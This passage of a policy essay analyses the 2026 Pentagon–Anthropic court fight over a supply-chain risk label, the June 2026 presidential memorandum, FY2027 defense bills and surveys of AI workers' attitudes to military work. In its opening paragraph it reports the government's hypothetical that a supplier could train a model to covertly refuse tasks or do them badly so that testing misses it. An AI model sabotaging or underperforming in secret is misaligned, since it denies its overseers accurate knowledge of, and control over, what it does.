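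The government's argument is stronger when it rests on how hard AI models are to inspect. Justice Department lawyers said that the models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't examine them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A supplier could in theory train a future model to refuse certain tasks or do them badly, and testing might not reveal it. This concern is real, but it applies to every AI supplier, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to train a model this way.

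The appeals court took a different view. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The ruling covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's information systems as well as the department's own use, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job and that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. (The case name uses the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

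Neither court doubted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier. The courts disagreed about whether it could call this company a security risk, and apparently about how far judges should question that decision. The appeals judges had earlier refused to suspend the designation, saying that one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war.

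In September, officials expected to finish moving classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other parts of the government, however, moved closer to Anthropic. By April, even the Pentagon's National Security Agency had reportedly started using the company's Mythos model.

The defense bill made less difference here than one might expect, since the Pentagon lost under the law that came from a defense bill and won under the separate law. Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings resembled Part B of section 889. Congress had authorized Part B in detail, but Judge Lin found that no law authorized Hegseth's ban.

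### The June memorandum and the FY2027 bills

On June 5, 2026, while both cases were pending, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which set the deadlines for faster AI purchasing and for a new autonomous weapons policy. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues report that it requires them to bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The Pentagon must also review its autonomous weapons policy every year and make sure that AI systems "respect the chain of command".

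Using several suppliers is a sensible response to the dispute. If one company refuses a use or goes out of business, the military can switch to another, and it has less reason to threaten the first. But competition won't preserve limits on use if the Pentagon requires every supplier to allow all lawful uses, because companies that want to keep a restriction will lose contracts to those that don't.

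The FY2027 bills include provisions to promote competition in AI purchasing, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The bills also address autonomous weapons, which could change what "all lawful uses" means. If Congress requires human judgment by law, using a weapon that violates the requirement is no longer lawful, and suppliers don't need to prohibit it by contract. Congress could restrict surveillance in the same way, but the Judiciary and intelligence committees mainly handle that subject, so it would be harder to settle in a defense bill.

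Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, thinks both bills reflect a wider effort by members of Congress to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, asked for safety and ethics rules in the final act. Senators of both parties also proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reporting could help the Pentagon learn more about the models it already uses, but it wouldn't settle who decides how to use them.

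Congress could also narrow section 3252. The law leaves unclear whether an "adversary" can be an American company. A 2012 Pentagon instruction on the original provision described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", and officials can interpret the last phrase broadly. A defense bill would be a suitable place for a clearer definition, but the Pentagon could still use the 2018 law unless Congress changed that too.

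### What AI workers think about military work

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google let the contract expire. The protest gave the impression that AI workers generally opposed military work.

Surveys from the following years found more varied opinions. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies for a 2020 CSET report. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and about a quarter were negative. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects, and the main reason for refusing was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the results. With 160 respondents, the margin of error is about eight percentage points on an evenly split question. People with strong views may also have been more or less willing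 to answer.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Roughly one in six invited researchers responded, and they worked in many countries, so the results don't describe American defense suppliers in particular. Both surveys collected responses in 2019.

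For RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), James Ryseff and colleagues surveyed employees of three Silicon Valley companies, defense contractor staff and graduates of leading computer science departments. The Silicon Valley employees were comfortable with many military uses, but about a third were uncomfortable with lethal ones. The survey predates ChatGPT and the large military contracts that followed, and three companies can't represent the whole industry.

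All three surveys suggest that AI workers' views depend a lot on the specific use. Anthropic's terms made a similar distinction, allowing intelligence analysis but prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare. This similarity doesn't mean most AI workers would have supported the company in 2026. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its appeal, but people who join a brief already agree with it. A new survey about specific contract terms would be more useful.

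### Does security framing increase support for AI rules?

There is little direct experimental evidence on whether warnings about China increase public support for AI regulation, though sponsors of AI bills often behave as if such warnings win votes. In a related study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

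The study gives some reason to doubt that discussing extreme risks pushes ordinary harms out of people's minds. But its headlines did not present AI as a contest with a foreign rival, and it mainly measured concern rather than support for a particular law. Reading a headline once is also very different from hearing the same argument for years.

A better survey would describe the same rule, such as mandatory testing of advanced models before release, to everyone. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group that the rule protects Americans from AI accidents, tell another that it protects American technology from China, and give the rest no reason. The China argument might increase support for testing, or it might persuade people that any delay helps China. President Trump used the argument in this second way to oppose separate state AI laws.

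Even a clear result from a survey of voters wouldn't show how members of Congress respond, because they decide partly based on what party leaders, companies and committee chairs want.

### The case for closer ties and the case for separation

The best argument for close ties between AI companies and the military is that the military will use AI anyway, and the developers know how their models fail. Anthropic described Claude's weaknesses in detail in emails to the Pentagon. A company that refuses all defense work can't give that advice, and the military may end up with a less careful supplier. Close ties can also give the armed forces better technology, since commercial companies now build the leading models.

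Critics of close ties worry about what the government can demand once a company depends on it. The Anthropic dispute makes this worry more credible because the administration not only canceled a military contract but also removed the company's products from civilian agencies and tried to cut it off from other private businesses. Other companies may now be more reluctant to criticize Pentagon policy, and some may avoid defense work, which would hurt the military too. At universities, rules meant for weapons research could discourage ordinary scientific work with foreign colleagues.

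Completely separating civilian and military technology doesn't seem realistic or desirable, especially since the same general-purpose models are useful to hospitals, banks and armies. Limiting how far a dispute with the Pentagon can affect a supplier's civilian business would be more practical. The Pentagon could refuse any contract whose terms it dislikes, while the supplier would keep its civilian customers unless the government had evidence of a real threat to them. The DeepSeek ban already makes a similar distinction, because it doesn't apply to a contractor's civilian work.
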